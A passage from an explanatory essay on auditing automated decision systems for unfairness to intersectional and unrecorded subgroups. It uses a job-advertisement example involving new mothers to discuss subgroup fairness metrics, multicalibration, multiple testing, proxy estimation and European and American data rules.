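The researchers in those experiments chose a second attribute in advance, usually race or age, and measured what happened to it. If a dataset records many characteristics, a program can instead search combinations of them for subgroups the system treats badly, including ones nobody thought to name. If the employer in the mothers example had recorded who was a new parent but only compared men with women, a search could find the new mothers, as long as its measure of unfairness didn't discount them for being too small a group.

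### A tolerance that depends on size

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues score each subgroup g by

α(g) × β(g) = (g's share of the population) × |overall rate − g's rate|.

A classifier is fair by this criterion if no subgroup scores above a tolerance γ. The rate can be either the share of people who get the positive outcome or the false positive rate. For the false positive rate, α counts only subgroup members who should not be flagged.

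The score equals the subgroup's shortfall in outcomes divided by the total number of people. After the employer's correction, 1,000 of the 2,000 people see the job advertisement. At that rate, 100 of the 200 new mothers would see it, but none do. This shortfall of 100, divided by 2,000, is 0.05, the same as the new mothers' 10 percent share of the population times their 50-point gap. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore passes an employer whose advertisement reaches no new mothers.

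| | Share of population | Rate before correction | Score before | Rate after correction | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 50% | 0.025 | 50% | 0 |
| Women | 50% | 40% | 0.025 | 50% | 0 |
| New mothers | 10% | 0% | 0.045 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Other women | 40% | 50% | 0.02 | 62.5% | 0.05 |

A tolerance of 0.01 would catch this, but every tolerance leaves some groups unprotected. With an overall rate of 50 percent, a tolerance of 0.01 still allows any group that makes up 2 percent or less of the population to be excluded entirely. Kearns and colleagues accept this because estimates for very small groups are unreliable.

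Himmelreich and colleagues object that the criterion lowers the standard for the people who may need protection most. They also see a perverse incentive for operators to collect little data about a group that is treated worse. A group with a 70-point gap scores 0.007 if it makes up 1 percent of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20 percent. At a tolerance of 0.01, that gap would pass the audit only in the first case.

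### Turning the search into a prediction problem

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 complete combinations. Kearns and colleagues also consider infinite collections of subgroups, which no program can check one by one. One example is the collection of subgroups defined by linear threshold functions. Such a function multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and puts everyone above some total in the subgroup.

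Their auditor is a program that receives each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision, plus the true outcome if it is checking false positives. It returns a subgroup that violates the tolerance or reports that it found none.

The search works by trying to predict the decisions from the attributes. In the mothers example, the rule "everyone sees the advertisement except new mothers" is right about all 200 new mothers and 1,000 of the 1,800 other people, or 60 percent of the total. Guessing would be right half the time. When the overall rate is 50 percent, a rule that separates a worse-treated subgroup from everyone else has an accuracy of exactly

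½ + 2 × α(g) × β(g).

The most accurate rule therefore identifies the subgroup with the highest score.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, because a fast algorithm for either would provide a fast algorithm for the other. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in a given class does clearly better. It is called "agnostic" because none of the rules has to fit the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can solve this task for every dataset, even if the rules only combine conditions with "and".

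This result concerns the worst possible datasets. On real data, ordinary methods such as logistic regression often find good rules, and the equivalence lets an auditor use them. If such an auditor finds a subgroup, anyone can confirm the gap in that dataset by counting, but an auditor that finds none may have missed one.

### The learner and the auditor

Correcting the treatment of one subgroup can harm another, so Kearns and colleagues repeat the search in a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner trains a classifier that balances accuracy against penalties for unfairness to the subgroups found so far. The auditor then looks for the subgroup that fares worst under the average of all the classifiers trained so far, and the learner adds a penalty for unfairness to that subgroup. The final system is a random mixture of these classifiers.

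The researchers prove that one version of the game gets close to the most accurate fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds, if both players can solve their search problems. They used a simpler version in their experiments, but they prove only that this version gets there eventually.

The employer's correction resembles a round of this game in which the auditor can name only men and women. If the auditor could also use parental status, it could name new mothers next. But the criterion doesn't require the learner to help them. A classifier that shows the advertisement to nobody also satisfies it, so only the learner's accuracy objective discourages levelling down.

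### Four datasets

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the simpler version on false positive rates, using linear models and subgroups defined by linear threshold functions.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 American communities | High rate of violent crime | 18, about race |
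| Law School | 2,053 people | Passing the bar exam | 4, about race, income, age and gender |
| Student | 396 people | Course performance | 5, about age, gender, relationships and alcohol use |
| Adult | 2,021 people | Income of at least $50,000 | 3, about age, race and gender |

On the crime data, the most accurate model had a subgroup with a score of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a tenth of the data. The method reduced the worst score it could find to below 0.005, but the share of wrong predictions rose from 12 to 16 percent. That is a third more mistakes, although Kearns and colleagues describe the losses in accuracy as mild. On the student data, the score fell to zero while the error rate rose by only 2 percentage points.

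They also tried a correction that equalises false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. It left much more subgroup unfairness than the subgroup method on three of the datasets, and did about as well on the law school data. It still usually reduced subgroup unfairness somewhat, with the student data as the exception. These experiments suggest that ordinary corrections often leave much of the subgroup unfairness in place, but not that they generally make intersectional subgroups worse off.

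Because the auditor might have missed a worse subgroup, the researchers ran a more thorough search on the crime data using just two features, the percentages of white and Black residents. They checked 400 subgroups in every round. At the start, 61 percent of them scored above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds, none scored above 0.0028.

The direction of the bias changed during the corrections. The first model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. By round 7, mostly Black communities had the higher false positive rate, and by round 13 the bias had switched back. An operator who stopped after a few corrections could have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

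These results are encouraging for finding and reducing unfairness within a dataset, but they provide little evidence about new cases because the researchers measured everything on the same records they used to train the models. On the Adult data, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds.

### Giving small groups full weight

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, avoid the discount for size by comparing rates as ratios. A system is ε-differentially fair if

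e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[Y = y | group i] / Pr[Y = y | group j] ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y and every pair of groups defined by a full combination of protected attributes. An ε of zero means identical rates, and the four-fifths threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. As with exact parity, a system that meets the limit for every full combination also meets it for each attribute alone.

In the version of the mothers example where the employer reaches 10 percent of new mothers and 60 percent of other women, the ratio is one sixth and ε is 1.79. If no new mothers see the advertisement, the ratio is zero and no finite ε is large enough. The worst-case ratio proposed by Ghosh and colleagues also falls to zero. Neither measure depends on whether new mothers are 10 percent of the population or 0.1 percent.

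Foulds and colleagues tested their measure on records of criminal defendants, with race and gender as protected attributes. A neural network trained with a penalty for differential unfairness was fairer to groups of every size, even by the Kearns score, but performed slightly worse. A network trained to reduce the Kearns score did not improve that score for small groups.

However, the worst-case ratio is sensitive to noise. Suppose a system gives each person a 50 percent chance of the positive outcome, and an auditor compares 100 groups of 20. By luck alone, the lowest group will typically have about 5 positive outcomes and the highest about 15. The worst-case ratio is then 0.33, which looks like severe discrimination. The Kearns criterion weights each group's gap by its share of the data, so these two groups, each with 1 percent of the data and a 25-point gap, score only 0.0025.

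Smoothing reduces this problem. Foulds and colleagues add a small constant to the count of each outcome in each group when they train a model. With a constant of 1, a group of two people with no positive outcomes gets an estimated rate of 1/4 instead of zero. For 200 new mothers with no positive outcomes, the estimate is 1/202, or 0.5 percent, so their exclusion remains obvious. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives a weaker guarantee that fairness in the data will carry over to the wider population.

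Himmelreich and colleagues suggest testing whether each group's rate m reaches a minimum c, instead of whether all rates are equal. With n people in the group, the margin of error is

1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

Suppose the minimum rate is 40 percent and 6 people in a group of 20 see the advertisement. The group's rate is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 17 points. Under the optimist's test, as it is called, the system is assumed to be fair and passes because the true rate could be above 40 percent. Under the pessimist's test, it is assumed to be unfair and fails. If 60 people in a group of 200 saw the advertisement, the margin would be about 5 points and the system would fail both tests.

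The pessimist's test gives operators a reason to collect more data on small groups. But its formula fails at the extremes, such as when a group has no positive outcomes, because it then gives a margin of zero even for a group of one. An auditor would need a different formula for such groups.

### Multicalibration

A model can also harm a subgroup by making wrong predictions about it. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that half of the people given a 50 percent chance of repaying a loan do repay. A model can be calibrated on average but not for a subgroup. Suppose it gives 1,000 people a 50 percent chance and 500 of them repay. If 200 of the 1,000 are new mothers and 160 of them repay, the model badly underestimates their repayment rate, which is 80 percent. It also overestimates the rate for the other 800, of whom 340, or 42.5 percent, repay.

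*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and need not be defined by a sensitive attribute. In the most demanding version, the collection includes every group that a reasonably small computation can identify.

Multicalibration would not detect the harm in the mothers example. The employer's model could accurately predict which new mothers are qualified even while the home-goods seller keeps the advertisement from reaching them. Multicalibration is more useful when the harm comes from a wrong prediction, as with a lender's refusals or Amsterdam's wrongful flags.

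Most methods need someone to define each group. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta often struggled to do that, and presents a method that needs only the features. The method trains a series of decision trees on the features and the original model's prediction. The trees learn where the predictions are too high or too low and correct them. Since a correction in one place can cause errors in another, the method repeats the process using the corrected predictions. It stops when another round no longer improves results on data set aside for checking. If the first round makes those results worse, it keeps the original model.

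The researchers compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets. They tested a large number of automatically generated groups and measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any of them. MCGrad did best on 10 datasets and reduced this measure by 56.1 percent on average, compared with at most 11.9 percent for the other methods. The researchers also tested short lists of groups chosen in advance. MCGrad wasn't given these lists, as two of the other methods were, but it still reduced miscalibration by 54 percent on average, compared with 51 percent for the better of those two. This is good evidence that a search can help particular groups without anyone naming them, provided the features that define them are available.

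Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed the existing calibration on 24 of 27 models. These tests measured overall performance, so they don't show which groups benefited. The method also outputs corrected predictions instead of a list of harmed groups. Someone would still have to compare the original and corrected predictions for mothers to find out whether the original model had underestimated them.

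Hansen, Devic and colleagues were less enthusiastic about such methods in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. Across 40,000 experiments with 10 models on 8 datasets, they found that an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups was often competitive with specialised ones, and that multicalibration could reduce accuracy. Tax and colleagues dispute both points. They may disagree partly because Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the largest error in any group, while Tax and colleagues mainly measured the strength of the evidence for an error.

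Ranking groups by strength of evidence also favours large ones, though less than the Kearns score does. For predictions around 50 percent, a one-point error for 100,000 people is about 6 standard errors, while a 20-point error for 100 people is only 4, so the larger group would count as the worse case. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports two measures for this reason. One can be small for a small group even when its predictions are badly wrong, and the other adjusts for group size before picking the worst group.

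### Automated scans and multiple testing

Some programs look for the worst-served parts of a dataset, often called slices. A simple scan might start with single conditions, such as "under 35", and keep adding conditions to the groups with the largest gaps. The method in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* works from a fixed list of groups instead. It divides each group by predicted score, finds the combination of group and score range with the largest average error, and corrects that error.

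The more groups a program examines, the more gaps it finds by chance. If an auditor tests the 2,592 subgroups that Himmelreich and colleagues counted for a European audit, and the system treats all of them identically, about 130 will still appear to be treated differently at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The auditor would then report only gaps with less than a 0.002 percent probability of arising by chance. The total exclusion of 200 new mothers would easily meet this threshold. But suppose 15 people in a group of 50 see an advertisement that half of the population sees. A gap at least that large in either direction has about a 0.7 percent probability of arising by chance, so the auditor would ignore it even if it were real.

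The correction can be stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results are related. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an alternative by Cherian and Candès, who use a bootstrap to provide statistical guarantees for many groups at once. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data to estimate how much results vary by chance.

Kearns and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting which subgroups the auditor may consider. They criticise an earlier scan by Zhang and Neill (2016) for trying to cover all possible subgroups, which makes chance findings a severe problem. If the class of subgroups is limited, then with enough data every subgroup's score will be close to its true value. The margin of error shrinks roughly in line with

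√(d × log n / n),

where n is the number of records and d measures how flexible the class is. For linear threshold functions of 18 features, d is 19. With the 1,994 communities in the crime data, the expression comes to about 0.27, ten times the largest score Kearns and colleagues found there. The formula leaves out a constant and describes the worst case, so the real error is probably much smaller, but the guarantee is of little practical use at that size.

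A more practical check is to search one part of the data and test the result on another. Suppose the scan finds the group in which 15 of 50 people saw the advertisement, and the auditor has set aside records of 50 more people from the same group. The auditor decides in advance to confirm the finding if no more than 18 of them saw it. If the group's true rate is 30 percent, the finding has an 86 percent chance of being confirmed. If the true rate is 50 percent, the chance is only 3 percent. The result needs no correction for multiple testing because the auditor runs one test on the new records instead of 2,592.

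The second sample also gives a better estimate of the gap's size, since a search tends to pick groups whose gaps look larger than they are by chance. Setting this sample aside leaves the auditor less data to search, which matters most for small groups. A sample from the same period also can't show whether the gap will persist when the population changes, as it may have in Amsterdam.

### Deciding which subgroups matter

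A confirmed gap may still have an innocent explanation. For example, if an auditor scans applicants for an engineering job, the group with the lowest selection rate may be people without engineering degrees, unless the scan compares only equally qualified applicants.

Some subgroups are also hard to describe. A linear threshold function might pick out communities where three times the percentage of one racial group minus twice the percentage of another exceeds some number. Kearns and colleagues suggest keeping the auditor's subgroups simple so that people can understand them. Groups defined by a few conditions joined by "and" are easier to discuss, though they aren't necessarily socially meaningful.

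In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) imagines a company that trains its hiring software on 25 years of applications. The company has promoted few Asian women, so the software rates them poorly. It also rates Asian men who hold work visas and attended East Coast universities above Asian men who are American citizens and attended West Coast universities. The second pattern could be a coincidence or deserve a remedy. Testing on new data would show whether the pattern persists, but not whether it is unjust.

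Kong considers deciding which groups are relevant a political question as well as a statistical one. Even limiting the search to groups with enough data can exclude people who are missing from the data because of past discrimination. This seems right, but a search can still reveal a pattern people hadn't considered. They can then look into its history and ask those affected about it.

### When the data lack the defining feature

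A search can use only the categories in the data. Kong describes airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female" before each scan. Nonbinary passengers may trigger false alarms whichever button the operator presses. Nobody can calculate their false alarm rate from the scanner's records, because the records have no category for them.

Dwork and Ilvento object that neither the Kearns method nor multicalibration offers any protection if a competitor selects people using a feature that is missing from the data. If the employer's records contain gender but not parental status, the auditor can score only men and women, and both score zero after the correction. If new mothers were spread evenly across racial groups, every combination of race and gender would also score zero, and the employer would pass at any tolerance.

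## Testing for a group whose membership is not recorded

When an employer's records leave out parental status, someone has to suspect that it matters and then get information about it from elsewhere.

### Choosing which groups to test

Dwork and Ilvento call a system "subgroup unfair" if it violates conditional parity once the auditor adds membership of a socially meaningful subgroup to the protected attributes. In the job-advertisement example, the auditor would compare equally qualified new mothers, new fathers, other women and other men. The definition doesn't specify which subgroups to add.

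They advise including any subgroup that an interacting system targets. An employer would therefore list the advertisers it competes with and identify whom they most want to reach. The targeting categories that a platform sells are a good place to start, because advertisers pay to use them. In a pipeline, the relevant subgroups are those that the other stages turn away.

A platform could also group women by how much rival advertisers bid to reach them, then compare how often each group was shown the job advertisement. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 review, reports that some researchers prefer variables closer to the cause of a disparity over standard demographic categories. If the women who drew the highest bids rarely saw the advertisement, the platform could then find out who they were. An employer can't run this test because it doesn't see rival bids.

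### A voluntary survey

The most direct method is to ask people whether they have young children. The number of answers needed depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, each group needs about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where p is the rate at which people see the advertisement and d is the gap. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. For a 5-point gap around 50 percent, n is about 1,570 people per group.

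A random sample of women won't contain equal numbers of new mothers and other women. If a fifth of them are new mothers, the auditor needs about 980 new mothers and 3,920 others, or 4,900 answers in all. If 30 percent of people respond, that takes more than 16,000 invitations. Testing more groups also requires a larger sample. With five candidate groups and a Bonferroni correction, a comparison between equal-sized groups needs about 2,340 people per group instead of 1,570.

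Doubling the size of a gap cuts the sample needed to detect it by three quarters. A very small sample would reveal the total exclusion in the mothers example. If new mothers saw the advertisement as often as women overall, which is half the time, the chance that ten randomly chosen mothers had all missed it would be about 1 in 1,000.

Finding the right people to ask is harder. Surveying applicants would miss everyone who never saw the advertisement. The platform would have to survey a random sample of the intended audience and match their answers to its delivery records, since people may not remember which advertisements they saw.

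The survey result will be biased if mothers' response rate depends on whether they saw the advertisement, but a low response rate alone doesn't bias it. Suppose the employer reaches 10 percent of new mothers and 60 percent of other women. If mothers who saw the advertisement are twice as likely to answer as mothers who didn't, the measured rate for mothers will be 18 percent, and the measured gap will be 42 points instead of 50.

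A survey lets people refuse to answer, but it creates a file of who has children, which the employer's hiring staff should never see. American lending has a precedent for keeping such data out of decisions. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) report in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that lenders may invite applicants to volunteer their race, on the understanding that the answer is only for checking compliance and won't affect the decision.

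### Linked records and test audiences

Sometimes another organisation already knows who the parents are. For example, a national statistics office might hold birth records. The platform could send the office a coded list of the intended audience, showing who saw the advertisement. The office would match the list to its records and return only totals. Amsterdam's remote tests worked similarly, except that the city held all the data itself.

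Linkage doesn't depend on people answering, but it assumes the office can match mothers as reliably as other women. Women who have recently had a child may be more likely to have moved or changed their surname, and birth records may not identify adoptive mothers. The legal agreements can take a long time. Linkage can also expose private information even if the office releases only totals. If the office publishes one total with a particular woman in the audience and another without her, the difference reveals whether she is a mother. The office can reduce this risk by withholding small counts or adding random noise.

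Outsiders who can't get anyone's records can build test audiences. They would recruit mothers and other women, upload the two groups as separate lists, and run the same job advertisement to each on the same budget. They would then compare how many people the advertisement reached on each list. Imana and colleagues argue that test advertisements would also strengthen the official audits of Meta.

This method assumes that the volunteers resemble other mothers and that the platform treats the test like a normal campaign. Researchers have to pay for recruitment as well as advertising. To detect a 5-point gap, they need about 1,570 women on each list whom the platform can match to accounts. If it matched only half, they would have to recruit twice as many. The platform also learns from the upload that everyone on a list has something in common, and it might work out what that is. Using a list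 made up only of mothers could also break a platform's ban on targeting job advertisements by parental status, so the researchers might need its permission.

### Estimating motherhood with a proxy

A proxy is usually cheaper than these methods because the auditor estimates who is a new mother from existing data. Suppose a model uses browsing history to flag 200 of the 1,000 women in the job-advertisement example as likely new mothers. Of the women it flags, 60 percent are new mothers, as are 10 percent of the women it doesn't flag. After the employer's correction, no new mother sees the advertisement and 62.5 percent of other women do.

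| | New mothers | Other women | Saw the advertisement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 50 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 450 | 56.25% |

The visible gap is 31.25 points, half the true gap of 62.5, because both rows mix mothers with other women. In general,

visible gap = (a − b) × true gap,

where a is the share of mothers among flagged women and b is their share among the rest. Here a − b is 0.5, so the auditor can recover the true gap by dividing 31.25 by 0.5. That requires knowing a and b for this particular audience, perhaps from a small survey of both rows. The dilution also makes small gaps harder to find. A true gap of 5 points would look like 2.5 points, and detecting it would take about 6,280 women per row instead of 1,570.

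The calculation assumes that mothers the proxy flags see the advertisement as often as mothers it misses. It also assumes that, among women who aren't mothers, those the proxy wrongly flags see the advertisement as often as those it doesn't flag.

This could easily fail in online advertising, because the home-goods seller doesn't know who is a mother either and probably bids on the platform's guess. If the auditor's proxy is that same guess, all 200 flagged women miss the job advertisement, including the 80 who have no baby. The 80 mothers whom the model missed see it as often as other unflagged women. If 62.5 percent of the 800 unflagged women see the advertisement, it reaches 25 percent of all mothers and 56.25 percent of all other women. The true gap is now 31.25 points, and the visible gap is 62.5.

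Chen and colleagues propose a different estimate for such cases. Instead of sorting people into groups, it weights them by probability, so a flagged woman counts as 0.6 of a mother and 0.4 of a non-mother. This is accurate if delivery depends only on the proxy and not on motherhood itself. The two estimates therefore work in opposite situations:

| Gap in percentage points | Seller reaches actual mothers | Seller reaches flagged women |
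|---|---|---|
| True gap | 62.5 | 31.25 |
| Visible gap | 31.25 | 62.5 |
| Visible gap divided by 0.5 | 62.5 | 125 |
| Weighted estimate | 15.6 | 31.25 |

A gap of 125 points is impossible, so here the auditor would know something was wrong. But if the seller used a mixture of the platform's guess and its own customer list, both estimates could be wrong and still look plausible. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) makes a related point about race. The weighted estimate is necessarily biased if decisions still depend on race after accounting for people's other features. That dependence is the discrimination an auditor is usually looking for.

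The auditor can test the assumption by surveying some mothers from each row and comparing how often they saw the advertisement. This seems the best use of a small survey, since it also provides a and b.

### How proxies have performed for race

Most research on proxies concerns race, which auditors often estimate from names and addresses. Chen and colleagues give an example of how this can exaggerate a racial gap in loan approvals. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents of one race and 30 of another, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates for the two races are 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood finds a gap of 100 points, because the proxy and the decision both depend on the address.

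In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured such errors using 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on file. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. They then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and postcode.

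Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when race was self-reported. About 22 percent of the people the proxy labelled Black had reported being white, and the researchers calculated that this mixing alone would shrink the gap to $1.71. But the gap they measured with the proxy was $3.42. The proxy's errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of each postcode, as did premiums.

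For Hispanic voters in the same data, the proxy slightly understated the gap, at $3.32 instead of $3.55, whereas it had exaggerated the gap for Black voters. Adjusting for age, gender and the wealth of the postcode didn't remove the exaggeration for Black voters, whose gap was $2.27 by proxy and $1.74 by self-report. The premiums were averages for a standard driver rather than what people paid, so the dollar amounts matter less than the direction of the errors.

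An auditor who used a motherhood proxy without checking it could also be wrong in either direction. Proxies for motherhood might be more or less accurate than names are for race.

### Bounds on the true gap

An auditor who doesn't trust either assumption can calculate a range of possible gaps instead. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that a proxy generally can't determine a gap exactly. The paper combines a dataset that contains the proxy and the outcome with another that contains the proxy and group membership, and finds the gaps consistent with both.

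In the first version of the mothers example, the auditor knows that 120 of the 200 flagged women are mothers and that 50 of the 200 saw the advertisement. The number of mothers who saw it could be anywhere from zero to 50 among the flagged women and from zero to 80 among the rest, so between zero and 130 of the 200 mothers saw it. The auditor can't tell from the proxy alone which group did better, because mothers could be anywhere from 62.5 percentage points behind other women to almost 19 points ahead.

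A more accurate proxy narrows the range a lot. Suppose 190 of the 200 flagged women are mothers and only 10 mothers are not flagged. If 6 flagged women and 494 others see the advertisement, at most 16 mothers saw it. The gap must then be between 52.5 and 62.5 points, so the auditor can prove serious exclusion without assuming anything about the proxy's errors.

### Correcting a system through a proxy

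An operator might use the proxy to fix the problem as well as measure it, by requiring equal delivery to flagged and unflagged women. But *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives examples in which a system treats the estimated groups equally but not the real ones.

The same thing can happen to the employer. Suppose it reaches all 80 flagged women who aren't mothers, and 320 of the 720 unflagged women who aren't mothers. The delivery rate is 40 percent in both the flagged and unflagged groups, but no mother sees the advertisement. The employer has repeated its original mistake, this time by reaching the women in the flagged group who are cheapest to reach.

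Guarantees are possible for some other measures. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study whether a model's predictions are accurate for groups that its operator can't identify. They prove that the calibration error for the true group is at most the error for the proxy group plus

min(e, √(MSE × e)),

where e is the share of people the proxy misclassifies and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The operator can calculate this limit without knowing anyone's true group, and can usually lower it by correcting the predictions for the proxy groups.

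The researchers tested this on survey data from about 200,000 Californians. When they hid race from a model that predicted income, the correction lowered the limit on the worst group's error from 0.21 to 0.13. When they hid sex from a model that predicted public health insurance, the limit fell from 0.25 to 0.09. In the second case, the data still recorded who had given birth in the past year, which helped the proxy identify women. An auditor looking for mothers, however, usually has data on sex but not on births.

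Like the Kearns score, this measure weights a group's error by its share of the population, so the limits offer little protection to small groups. In the mothers example, the proxy misclassifies 160 of 1,000 women, so e is 0.16. With an MSE of 0.1, the added term is about 0.126. New mothers are a fifth of the women, so their predictions could be wrong by an average of 63 points even if the proxy groups had no error. Bharti and colleagues' method is more useful when the proxy is very accurate. It applies to a model's predictions rather than to who sees an advertisement.

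### Testing before and after the correction

A single test after a correction can show that mothers fare worse, but not whether the correction caused it. The auditor also needs the same measurements from before the correction, and should report each group's rate as well as the gap. Otherwise, as with Lighthouse Reports' finding about parents in Amsterdam, nobody can tell whether one group lost or another gained.

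With a proxy, even the separate rates can mislead. These are the figures for the employer's correction:

| Share who see the advertisement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged women | 20% | 25% |
| Women not flagged | 45% | 56.25% |
| New mothers | 0% | 0% |
| Other women | 50% | 62.5% |

An auditor who looked only at the first row would report that likely mothers had gained 5 points. In fact, the ten additional flagged women who saw the advertisement were all women the proxy had wrongly flagged. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to delivery, the auditor can get the last two rows from the first two. Writing F for the flagged rate and U for the unflagged rate,

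mothers' rate = ((1 − b) × F − (1 − a) × U) / (a − b).

Before the correction this is (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.45) / 0.5, or zero, and the later figures also give zero.

If the samples from two periods are separate, detecting a 5-point change in a gap requires about 3,140 people per group in each period, twice as many as detecting a 5-point gap in a single period. Following the same people can reduce this number, and it also shows how many individuals gained or lost, which totals can hide.

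Other advertisers' bids may also change between the two periods. Home-goods sellers might spend more before Christmas, for example, and the auditor could mistake the effect for harm from the correction. Where possible, the operator should run the old and new versions at the same time on randomly chosen halves of the audience, much as the paired campaigns did for Meta's system.

The test should measure the final outcome, after all competitors have acted and every stage is complete. For an advertisement, this means counting the people who saw it rather than the employer's bids or the number of showings. For hiring, it means following applicants through to job offers. An auditor who also measures each stage can see where mothers drop out.

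### European and American rules

European law gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including data on health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets organisations that develop or use AI, whether or not the system is high-risk, use such data to detect and correct bias. For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, it explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. The duties for high-risk employment systems don't apply until December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

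*Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets strict conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must limit access to the data and its re-use, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It should therefore finish testing the correction before it deletes any data, since until then it doesn't know whether the correction worked.

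Other parties are not allowed to receive or access the data, which could rule out sending it to a statistics office to be linked with other records. But parenthood is not a protected category, so a record that someone has a child is ordinary personal data, which an organisation still needs a legal reason to use. A record of a pregnancy or recent birth probably counts as health data and would then fall under Article 4a.

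In the United States, asking an applicant about children is legally risky even if the purpose is to prevent discrimination. The EEOC wrote in an informal letter that the question doesn't itself violate Title VII, but that a judge or jury would probably presume the answer influenced the decision. The agency's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Marital Status or Number of Children* adds that they may presume this even if the employer asks both men and women. An employer would be safer if an independent researcher ran the survey and shared only the totals.

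American mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race, but most other lenders generally aren't allowed to require it. Regulators have instead used proxies to estimate race, and Chen and colleagues recount that one such estimate supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the method overstated disparities. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance to insurers also contemplate inferring protected characteristics. Regulators will therefore sometimes accept estimates, but these rules don't require anyone to estimate who is a mother.

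### Objections to being classified

Little evidence seems to have been published on what mothers think about audits that would classify them. The closest objections come from Europe's data protection authorities. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they asked lawmakers to keep the use of sensitive data for bias testing strictly necessary and clearly limited.

A mother could reasonably object that a list of mothers is what a discriminating employer would want. She may not believe a promise to use it only for testing, and a leak or a change of policy could prove her right. Proxies raise a further problem because using them involves guessing who is a mother. In the example, the model wrongly flags 80 women as new mothers, some of whom might have lost a pregnancy or be unable to have children. It could also flag a pregnant woman before she has told anyone.

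Someone also has to decide who counts as a mother. A definition based on birth records could leave out adoptive mothers and stepmothers, who may face the same assumptions at work.

Refusing to classify people for an audit doesn't stop the home-goods seller from using a platform's existing parental categories. Bharti and colleagues make a similar argument about predictive models, which often learn sensitive characteristics indirectly, but acknowledge that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination.

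This argument is strongest when the platform counts people using categories it already has and releases only totals. It is much weaker when an employer would have to build a new list of its own applicants. Surveys also have an advantage that the sample-size calculations leave out, because a woman can decline to answer a survey but can't decline a proxy nobody has told her about. An organisation that uses a proxy should therefore at least disclose it and let people opt out, even if the estimates become less accurate.
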